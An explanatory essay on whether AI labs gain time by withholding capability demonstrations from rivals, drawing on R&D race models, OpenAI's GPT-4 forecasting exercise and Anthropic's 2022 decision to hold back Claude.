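# Withholding AI capability demonstrations to avoid speeding up rivals

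## What AI labs withhold and how a demonstration could help rivals

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each usually has systems the public has not yet seen, mostly because ordinary product work remains to be done before release. Occasionally, though, a lab has withheld a finished model, or part of one, at least partly because showing it might help competitors or push them to hurry. Withholding it might delay rivals who do not know what is possible and give everyone more time to prepare, but rivals may develop the same capability anyway, in which case the lab has only let someone else announce it first.

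A capability demonstration is any act that shows outsiders what an AI system can do, such as publishing a test score, a few samples, a preview or the full system. Withholding means deliberately not showing something that exists, whether a result, its method, its outputs or the system itself, so a lab that simply hasn't finished its model isn't withholding anything.

### What there is to show

A lab can be open about one thing and closed about another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treated openness as several separate dimensions (code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals), each a matter of degree. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lined up AI systems from 2018 to 2022 by how much access outsiders got, from fully closed to fully open. For the narrower question of what a rival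 can learn, six layers matter:

1. That a result exists. At the closed end of Solaiman's scale only a select group inside the lab knows about the system, even after training has finished.
2. How good it is. The lab publishes test scores or samples. Samples can flatter: Solaiman mentions image generators whose makers showed only animals or human silhouettes, which gives outsiders a poor idea of the range.
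3. How the lab did it. This covers the training code, the settings, the data and any paper that explains them.
4. The model's outputs, meaning the text, code or pictures it produces. For a reasoning model these include the chain of thought, the text that the model writes for itself before it answers. A lab can show the answer and hide the chain.
5. Access to the model, so that outsiders can put their own questions to it, on a website or through a programming interface (API). In a limited preview, the lab shows results publicly but gives access only to users it has chosen.
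6. The model's weights. These are the strengths of the connections inside a neural network, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts to improve performance. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the lab cannot recall them.

A lab can easily release one layer and withhold another. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document on what a model can do and how it behaved in tests) for a model it was not selling, which it had never done before, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Withheld layers also leak. Outsiders with only API access to OpenAI's GPT-3 worked out the sizes of the models behind it, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights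 later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman reports both incidents and adds that a lab cannot fully monitor whether its chosen users share a password or a screen.

### How showing could speed a rival up

At minimum, a demonstration gives rivals a feasibility signal, the news that something can be done, without any account of how. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, used the nuclear bomb as his example and wrote that the "mere demonstration" that such a thing is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to replicate it and succeed. A research lab has more ideas than computers to try them on, and many of the ideas will fail. Once it knows that something in a given direction works, it can concentrate its effort there and has a reason to keep going after the first few failures. News that a result exists is enough to have this effect, but a credible score strengthens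 it by also showing rivals how much they stand to gain.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on stage in 2026, in Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it". He was explaining why several developers' coding models became good at about the same time. But he listed this reason after better reasoning, feedback from users and enough data, and labs that had those three things in common might well have made good coding models at about the same time without learning from one another that it was possible. The remark is therefore good evidence that the head of a frontier lab believes this knowledge helps developers, but poor evidence of how much time it saves them.

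How much a demonstration saves rivals must depend on how much they doubted the result. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that several of the company's founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which show that models improve predictably as they get bigger and train on more data. A rival who already believes this learns little from seeing a bigger model do better, but could learn a good deal from seeing a new training method work when nobody was sure it would.

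A demonstration can also contain clues to the method. Papers and training code reveal the most, but rivals can also work backwards from published results or from access to the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its reasoning model o1, did not explain how to build the model. Its graphs still showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time spent thinking about each question, which gave rivals a hint about where to use their computing power. Access lets rivals probe the model directly, as outsiders did with GPT-3. Some clues spread without any demonstration. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways in which ideas spread between labs.

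Rivals can also use a model's outputs as training data. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, typically a stronger one. Labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and nothing technical stops a competitor from doing the same with another lab's model. A few showcase samples are not much use for this, because distillation takes outputs in bulk, which in practice requires access to the model. Chains of thought are especially valuable because they contain the working as well as the answer.

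In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is Anthropic's own account, which it used to argue for export controls. If the numbers are even roughly right, rivals will go to a lot of trouble to get a model's outputs.

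Race pressure is the push that a rival's progress gives a lab to spend more, move faster or release sooner. A lab can redirect its staff in response to a rival's model without learning anything about how the model works. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025, under pressure from Google's Gemini 3 and other rivals, Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI to move resources to ChatGPT, and delayed other projects, including advertising. Google had declared its own "Code Red" over ChatGPT three years earlier. Both companies were reacting to products that the public could use and that threatened their business. This suggests that public access adds strongly to race pressure, but it is harder to say whether a test score alone would have caused the same reaction. Race pressure matters partly because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the pace of development can push companies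 to put speed ahead of managing risks.

A demonstration can put pressure on rival labs through their investors. When DeepSeek's cheap and capable models drew attention in January 2025, William Falcon, who runs the AI software company Lightning AI, said in a Fortune article (2025) that such models could call the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic into question. Such doubts might speed a lab up by pushing it to rush out something impressive, or slow it down by leaving it with less money to build anything. One executive's remark isn't enough to tell which.

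Releasing the weights helps rivals in these ways and also gives them the model itself, so they do not need to copy it.

### Why labs hold back

A lab may withhold work to avoid starting a race, to keep a commercial lead, or to keep a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. Anthropic gave the first reason in 2023, when it explained why it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". On the commercial motive, Bostrom pointed out that having a technology exclusively can be profitable even for a short time, because copying takes time and effort and because the first to know that a technology has become feasible can make money from that knowledge. Preventing misuse is Anthropic's stated reason for *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software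 flaws only to organisations that would use it for defence.

Labs often withhold information for several reasons at once, and they sometimes say so. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. When OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought in 2024, its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

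Competitors cannot train on a chain of thought they cannot access, whatever the lab's motive for hiding it. A purely selfish decision to withhold could therefore slow the field as much as a noble one, and a lab's stated reason, even if sincere, is no evidence of how much delay the decision caused.

The motive does influence which layers a lab closes. A lab worried about misuse can publish scores freely, because a score does not break into anybody's computer. It thereby leaves the feasibility signal intact, and probably much of the race pressure. A lab guarding its lead will often sell the product and hide the recipe, with a similar result. It is mainly the lab worried about a race that has a lasting reason to hide the good news itself. (A company planning a surprise launch has one too, but only until the launch.)

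### Three dates and an invented example

The time gained by withholding a demonstration is how much later one of three dates falls as a result, so anyone assessing whether withholding gained time has to specify which date they mean. The first-showing date is when the public first sees the capability from any lab. The rival-arrival date is when a second lab has a system of about the same capability. The frontier date is when the capability first exists anywhere, whether or not it has been shown.

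A lab can have a capability long before first showing it. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), a fuller transcript of the same Stripe talk, Altman recalled that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it, and that almost nobody outside the company knew. He was describing how strange those months felt, not a policy towards rivals.

Suppose Lab A finishes a system in June and could show it immediately. Its rival would finish a comparable system the following January if it worked alone, or by October if it saw Lab A's result in June. Suppose also that the rival shows whatever it builds immediately.

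| | A shows in June | A stays silent | A stays silent, but a rumour gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-showing date | June | January | November |
| Rival-arrival date | October | January | November |
| Frontier date | June | June | June |

If A stays silent, the public sees the capability seven months later than it would have, but the rival arrives only three months later. The three-month figure measures how much A's silence slowed anyone down, though it is easy to quote the seven-month figure by mistake. The frontier date does not move, since A had the system in June either way, and if A keeps building, its next system comes on schedule too. Meanwhile, the gap between what labs have privately and what the public has seen (the overhang) grows, and in January it can close all at once.

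The last column weakens the case for secrecy. The rival hears that A has something, takes it seriously, and arrives in November, so A's silence delays it by only one month. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* acknowledges such a leak: press reports about the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, came before the official announcement. Secrecy can also strengthen a rumour. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

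With a real lab, nobody gets to see more than one column. The lab either shows its result or it doesn't, and the delay to its rival is always the difference between a date that happened and an estimate of one that did not. The estimates have to come from cases, and in the best-known ones the labs closed quite different layers:

| Case | What the lab showed at the time | What it kept back at the time |
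|---|---|---|
| Claude, Anthropic, 2022 | Safety research | The model, which had no public release |
| o1-preview, OpenAI, September 2024 | Scores, graphs, sample chains of thought, a usable model | The raw chains of thought behind users' answers; the training recipe |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator, February 2024 | Results | Access, except for chosen users |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, April 2026 | Scores, examples of software flaws it had found, a long model card | Access, except for the launch partners and over 40 other organisations |

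## What race models and forecasters predict

In the invented example, Lab A's rival finished three months sooner because it had seen A's result. Economists and philosophers have built models of research races that help show when such a speedup should be large and when it should be zero. In some models, seeing the result delays the rival instead, because it learns how far behind it is and gives up. The models show that the effect depends on several things, above all what the rival believed beforehand, but they don't supply real dates.

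### Ideas and details

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. According to *Types of information hazards*, a summary of this scheme, a data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard lies in the general idea alone. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to something potent raises the risk, even though people already know about it.

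A training recipe or a set of weights is the AI counterpart of the blueprint. Showing that a capability is possible is an idea hazard, and hiding the recipe doesn't reduce it. A highly publicized launch could also be an attention hazard, even if every rival's researchers already knew the capability was possible, because their managers and investors hear about it too.

Bostrom classified risks but did not measure them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a rough estimate that details stolen by spies sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. That estimate doesn't cover what the Soviets gained from simply knowing, after August 1945, that the bomb worked. A lab deciding whether to publish a score needs to estimate this second kind of gain, which is harder.

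### A search that may have no answer

A feasibility signal is useful only to a rival that doubts the capability is achievable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a two-stage research race in which firms have such doubts, because they don't know the hazard rate of the first stage. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a search that has failed so far will succeed. Each firm sees immediately when a competitor completes the first stage.

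In Choi's model, a competitor's success has two effects on a firm. The firm falls further behind, which lowers its chance of winning. But it also learns that the problem may be easier than it feared, which shortens the time it expects to need. Choi summed up this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger. Choi thought the model might also explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation they have already made.

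A capability demonstration can encourage a rival most when failure has already discouraged it. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that are unsure how easy an innovation is to achieve. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research spending and sometimes leave the race.

Some arithmetic gives a feel for the time at stake. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that an approach can work at all. If it can, full effort succeeds at a rate of about 10% a month. Call the starting belief p, the monthly rate λ and the number of failed months t. The rival's belief that the approach is feasible is then:

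p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the probability that the approach works and the rival has been unlucky. The denominator adds the probability that the approach could never have worked. After 12 failed months, e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, so the probability of bad luck is 0.15 and the probability of impossibility is 0.50. The belief that the approach works is then 0.15 divided by 0.65, or about 23%.

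Suppose the approach works, but the rival cuts this project to a quarter of the effort because it would rather use its computers for other work. Its monthly chance of success falls to 2.5%, so it will need another 40 months on average. If Lab A demonstrates the capability, the rival returns to full effort and needs about 10. By staying silent, Lab A delays the rival's expected success by about 30 months while hiding only the fact that it succeeded.

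The whole gain comes from the cut in effort, as other assumptions about the cut show:

| Rival's effort if A stays silent | Average further wait if A stays silent | Average further wait if A shows | Time bought on the rival-arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never arrives | 10 months | No limit |
| A quarter | 40 months | 10 months | 30 months |
| Half | 20 months | 10 months | 10 months |
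| Full | 10 months | 10 months | None |

The bottom row shows a rival that was already 99% sure. The same 12 failures would leave it about 97% sure, with little reason to cut anything. It would arrive at the same time whether or not A stayed silent, so A's silence would affect only who announced first.

The formula gives the rival's belief, but not how the rival acts on it. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2016) treat research as worth its cost when the belief times the success rate times the prize exceeds the monthly cost of research. At a belief of 23% and a success rate of 10% a month, that holds for any prize worth more than the cost of about 43 months of research. Many people at frontier labs think the prize is far bigger than that, so a rival lab might continue at full effort despite serious doubts, which would also put it in the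 bottom row. The case for silence is stronger when the rival has several promising approaches and too few computers, because even a small doubt can then lead it to move computers to another approach.

Thirty months is also too high because it depends on nobody else showing the rival anything in the meantime. With several labs at work, one of them may well do so long before the 40 months are up.

A demonstration that reveals part of the method can speed up even a rival that is already fully convinced the capability is possible. If the clues double the rival's monthly rate to 20%, it arrives in 5 months instead of 10. Hiding the method can therefore delay a rival even when hiding the news would not.

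### When a visible lead puts rivals off

All this assumes that good news about the problem makes the rival try harder. The rival might instead conclude from A's result that it has lost, and spend its money on something else. In the older race models that Song and Zhao review, firms compete hardest when they are close together. A lab with a long lead would then do well to reveal it, because if it kept quiet, a rival that might have quit would stay in the race.

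Economists have recently worked out when firms should disclose progress to deter rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Kocourek and Kováč identify when announcing a breakthrough discourages a competitor from continuing. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that something is feasible and that the announcer is further ahead. In their model, firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as similar attempts by states to deter rivals.

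But the prediction that followers become discouraged doesn't hold in every race model. In many models, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of success, so a firm that has worked for five years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started this morning. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let firms build up knowledge instead and found that under some conditions the firm that is behind works to catch up.

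In Ding's model, publishing a warning about a dangerous capability can make a rival lab either more or less inclined to hurry. Laboratory A has verifiable evidence that its system can do something dangerous, and can publish a warning so that defenders protect themselves. Laboratory B reads the warning too. Confirmation of the danger makes hurrying less attractive to B, since both labs suffer if there is an accident. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so B also infers that A has probably made progress, which makes hurrying more attractive as long as B can still catch up.

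B speeds up if its belief that A is advanced reaches a threshold:

(cost of hurrying + added accident risk − gain from hurrying if A is not advanced) / (extra gain from hurrying if A is advanced)

In Ding's worked example, the two costs are 3 each, and B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing otherwise, so speeding up is worthwhile for B only if the probability that A is advanced exceeds 6/10. With a moderate reward for reporting, B speeds up after about 61% of warnings, even though the warnings contain no instructions or performance figures. If A can also warn defenders through a confidential channel that reaches somewhat fewer of them, B speeds up after only about 8% of the remaining public warnings.

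The result holds only if B can still catch up. Ding notes that if A's lead were insurmountable, progress by A would make hurrying less valuable to B, and news of it would discourage B. Such news could therefore speed B up or slow it down, depending on whether B thinks the market is still open and what it would earn by coming second.

Coming second seems to be worth a lot to frontier labs. Google and OpenAI each declared a "Code Red" in response to a strong competing product. Ding also cites OpenAI's own report that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, even though somebody might already have solved it.

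These few anecdotes are skewed towards cases where a demonstration encouraged rivals, because companies rarely announce that they have dropped a project. Deterrence may well work on smaller developers who can't afford to follow. Encouragement is the safer prediction for well-funded labs that are closely matched.

### What rivals make of silence

A competitor's silence can also be informative. Song and Zhao's model lets firms hide a success, which Choi's did not, so a firm has to interpret a competitor's silence.

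Suppose the rival with 12 failed months thinks that Lab A is trying the same approach just as hard and would announce any success at once. The rival then counts A's quiet year as another 12 failed months. This doubles the exponent in the formula, and the rival's belief falls to about 8% instead of 23%. If A has in fact succeeded, its silence has misled the rival into thinking the problem is harder than it is.

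This works only while the rival expects A to announce its successes. If the rival expects A to hide them, it learns very little from A's quiet year, and its belief stays near 23%. In Song and Zhao's model, the rival can still infer that A has not finished the final product, because A would have shown that. A lab that usually publishes everything therefore gains more from silence than a lab known for secrecy, at least until its rivals notice the change.

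Song and Zhao also worked out when a firm would hide a first-stage success. Disclosing secures a reward but gives the competitor the solution, so it concedes more than most capability demonstrations do. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success but hides a later one, hoping that its discouraged competitor is about to quit. A firm that still has no success after long enough leaves the race. This fits the Bayesian example, where silence helps most against a rival that is about to give up. It also means that a lab could have reason to withhold in those circumstances even if it didn't care about safety.

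Rivals learn even less from silence when disclosure is rare. Ding's figures imply that B initially sees a 22% chance that A is advanced. A public warning raises this to 60%, while silence lowers it only to about 20%. Advanced labs with dangerous findings are also less likely to report them (18% do, against 28% of other labs), because they lose more if a rival speeds up. B knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of A's progress than it otherwise would be.

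Rivals who hear nothing may also guess too high, so a lab can provoke a race by hiding a weak position as well as by showing a strong one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the Americans could not easily check because the real numbers were secret. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learnt of its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

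### Races in which hurrying costs safety

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about danger more than speed. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

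A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, because a team gains at most one point by abandoning all precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

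| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but a lab that has finished and tested a model already knows how good it is, so it can only choose between the last two columns. In the first three rows, open knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely, an effect Armstrong and colleagues called "the curse of too much information".

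Private knowledge is usually safer because a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both are. The leader's safety level is the gap between them divided by the enmity level, e, up to a maximum of 1. As skill comes to matter more, a field made up entirely of weak teams becomes rare, but a close runner-up remains fairly common. Open knowledge is safer only in the bottom row, where recklessness counts for more than skill and enmity is moderate.

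Emery-Xu and colleagues made winning partly a matter of luck. They kept the trade-off between safety and performance, took two states as the competitors, and gave state i, with performance kᵢ, this chance of beating state j:

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Emery-Xu and colleagues call the number m decisiveness. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the better performer becomes certain to win. Letting states see each other's capabilities can now help, because they may find that they are far apart and compete less hard. But if they find that they are close, they may cut safety to get ahead. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, open knowledge is the more dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. At that point, a lead worth a tenth of a state's full range of safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%.

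They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows what works, and high when developers are improving something that exists. If that is right, the danger model and the Bayesian example imply conflicting advice for a lab. Showing a new training method saves rivals the most time, but it happens at the early stage, when open knowledge should make races safer. Showing a bigger version of a familiar model saves rivals little time, but it may reveal that they are close enough to win by cutting corners on safety.

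Emery-Xu and colleagues offer the satellite Sputnik as a case of open knowledge between close rivals. Before the Soviet launch in October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. Afterwards he pushed the delayed Vanguard project, and the first American satellite went up four months later. Four months is too short to build a programme from nothing, so the Americans almost certainly knew already that satellites were possible. The launch seems to have increased race pressure by making them care more about the race, while adding almost nothing to what they knew about feasibility. From 1964 to 1966 the United States was spending over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA, to win the space race.

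Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of successful secrecy. It began a hidden nuclear weapons programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. But the secrecy was incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel, and it isn't obvious that any of South Africa's neighbours could have raced. The researchers also chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

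Neither danger model represents calendar time, so neither can be used to estimate how far withholding would move any of the three dates. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins regardless, and only how recklessly it builds changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fix each state's budget in advance, which rules out the most obvious response to a rival's demonstration, spending more. Both models change what everybody knows at once, whereas a lab deciding about its own result controls only part of that information.

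Bostrom argued that even a few months' lead could matter. If a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of an advanced AI is working, a developer needs a lead of more than six months to do that work and still be first. With a shorter lead, it has to skip the work or let a less careful competitor pass. Bostrom thought that openness would tighten the race mainly by giving everyone the same algorithms and code. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, whose effect he called "mixed", because it might worsen the race but would also let governments and the public see what was coming and prepare. He added that whatever a lab reveals long before the critical stage may have spread anyway by then, so early openness may do little harm.

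Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race at speed 1 or keep to a slower, safer pace g. Each firm keeps to the slower pace for fear that its competitor will notice a breach and start racing too. But if the competitor notices only after a lag L, the cheating firm gains and keeps a lead of L·(1 − g). With an eight-month lag and a safe pace of half speed, the lead is four months of full-speed work. Longer lags make restraint harder to sustain, so both firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it.

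This is close to the opposite of withholding, and the two approaches rest on different assumptions. Withholding assumes that other labs would otherwise race, and it is a way for one lab to slow them. If the labs are already trying to restrain one another, hidden models make cheating possible. A model can stay hidden for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about eight months before showing it to the public.

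### The forecasts OpenAI commissioned for GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked what it called expert forecasters how changes to the launch might affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. Section 2.12 of the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, describes this as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner.

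OpenAI asked forecasters to predict how changes to GPT-4's launch would affect acceleration, and picked them for their numerical track records in forecasting competitions. The changes involved features such as the timing of the launch, the communications strategy and the way OpenAI would sell the model. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two of these, which were waiting a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than it had publicised GPT-3.

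OpenAI immediately qualified the advice about publicity. It said it had learned from recent launches that a quiet approach can have limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It did not name the launches, though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the obvious candidate. The caveat makes sense because if anyone can try a model on a website, users will spread the word and rivals can see for themselves what it does. Quiet publicity probably helps more when outsiders can't try the result, and in that case the lab could simply not publish.

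In a separate part of the exercise, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's most likely international effect would be to raise demand for competitors' products in other countries. This demand could speed up AI development even if competitors learned nothing technical from GPT-4. OpenAI also listed factors that could speed up development regardless of what it did with GPT-4, including governments' innovation policies and the know-how that scientists share.

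OpenAI published no numbers for these forecasts. Readers can't tell how many forecasters took part, what the indicators were, how far the forecasters disagreed, or how much a six-month delay would have slowed rivals. OpenAI called the approach "still experimental".

Even the length of the earlier delay is unclear. OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one of the reasons it spent time on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before launching GPT-4. The version of the GPT-4 system card in OpenAI's technical report gives this time as six months, while another version gives eight. Neither figure measures how long OpenAI held GPT-4 back to avoid speeding up rivals, because it had other reasons for the delay.

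The exercise is still some evidence that delay and a quieter launch would help, but not of how much. Forecasters with good records predicted this about a particular model just before its launch, and OpenAI published their answer although it was about to do otherwise. The forecasters earned their records on questions that eventually got an answer, but nobody can check their forecast about delay because OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the further six months.

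## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, and chose not to release it. The company was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors and rival companies rushed into the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the world probably gained a few months because his company waited. His estimate can be checked against the dates, because enough people on both sides have described what happened.

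### What people at Anthropic have said

Anthropic first explained the decision in March 2023, in its essay on AI safety. It wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had prioritized safety research over public deployment. It also tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing about how they worked. Anthropic had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. The size of that gap doesn't affect whether Claude was safe to use, so it would matter only if Anthropic was worried about what others would learn from seeing Claude.

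*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, gives a fuller account. It reports that Claude finished training in the summer of 2022, and that Amodei decided to keep testing it internally because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. ChatGPT was released "some three months later", which puts the decision at about the end of August. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected it was the right thing to do, "but it's not totally clear-cut". Perrigo pointed out that a race began anyway and that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. He thought the market rewarded AI companies for taking risks and punished them for restraint.

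Tom Brown, another co-founder, made holding Claude back sound less like a decision. In a 2025 podcast interview reproduced in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, he recalled that "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, the company had a version of Claude running as a bot in Slack, the workplace chat program. Anthropic didn't know whether it wanted to launch the bot as a product, or whether launching would be good for the world. It also lacked the computers and software needed to run a model for many users. Brown thought Anthropic had "hesitated for too long" over building this infrastructure because it was unsure about launching.

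Amodei returned to the subject in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI systems safely. After "someone else" released a chatbot and the race began, Anthropic felt free to release its own, but he said that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said that it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He did not believe that only Anthropic knew how powerful the models were, because "a couple of other companies" could see it too.

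These accounts agree on the motive but date Claude differently. One puts it nine months before ChatGPT, which would be about the start of March 2022, while Anthropic's own essay gives spring and Perrigo gives summer. Brown also said yes when his interviewer suggested summer. The accounts may be describing different stages of the same work, such as the first trained model, a bot that staff could talk to, and a version fit for the public. How long Anthropic can be said to have waited depends greatly on which stage is counted.

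### The rumour that set ChatGPT's launch date

According to a New York Times article from early February 2023, republished by Khaleej Times, OpenAI spent 2022 working towards GPT-4 and meant to release it in early 2023 "along with a few chatbots" through which people could try it. In mid-November, an executive told staff that they would instead release a chatbot in two weeks, built on an older model, which confused some employees. OpenAI updated a chatbot it had already built but not released, and launched it as ChatGPT 13 days later.

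Three people with knowledge of OpenAI described the original plan. According to the article, the plan changed because some executives worried that rival companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4, and because they thought an early release would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. The article did not name the rivals.

Reuters reported in June 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Sam Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, 2026). ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), also attributes the rush to rumours about an Anthropic chatbot.

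Forbes had given a different explanation in February 2023, one that does not involve Anthropic. According to its report, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. It changed its mind in November, when those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were causing great excitement about AI.

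All of these reasons could have played a part, since releasing an existing chatbot took little effort. But only the fear that somebody else was about to go first explains why the launch had to happen within two weeks. Stable Diffusion had been out since August, and OpenAI could have collected feedback just as well from a launch in December or January. Sources mentioned this fear to The New York Times within about ten weeks of the launch, before anyone had much reason to rewrite the history. The link to Anthropic in particular rests on later recollections, at least in Reuters' case, and those were published while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public first.

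If the rumour did hurry OpenAI, it did so only through race pressure, by raising the prospect of coming second. OpenAI had already built its own chatbot, so it didn't need evidence that one was feasible, and the rumour contained no scores, samples or method.

It isn't clear how the news got out. One of Brown's interviewers recalled that Y Combinator, the start-up investor behind the podcast, had the Claude bot in its Slack. If that was before ChatGPT, people outside Anthropic were already using Claude, and any of them could have talked about it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew each other well. In InfoCaptor's transcript, Brown recalls that about 25 people from OpenAI had joined Anthropic within its first few months.

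### Counting the months

Claude's story fits the invented example of Lab A and its rival, though only the version with the rumour happened. The other dates assume that Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022, when, according to Perrigo, it made the decision, and that OpenAI would otherwise have kept to its plan for early 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the plan could have meant any date from January to then.

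| | First-showing date for a chatbot of this quality | Delay compared with an August launch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Claude | End of August 2022 | None |
| Anthropic keeps quiet, but OpenAI hears a rumour | 30 November 2022 | 3 months |
| Anthropic keeps quiet and OpenAI hears nothing | January to mid-March 2023 | 4 to 6½ months |

Withholding Claude delayed the first showing by about three months, and the rumour removed between one and three and a half months of the delay that complete secrecy might have gained. The three-month estimate would hold even if Forbes was right and the rumour had no effect on OpenAI, because it depends only on when ChatGPT appeared and when Claude could have appeared.

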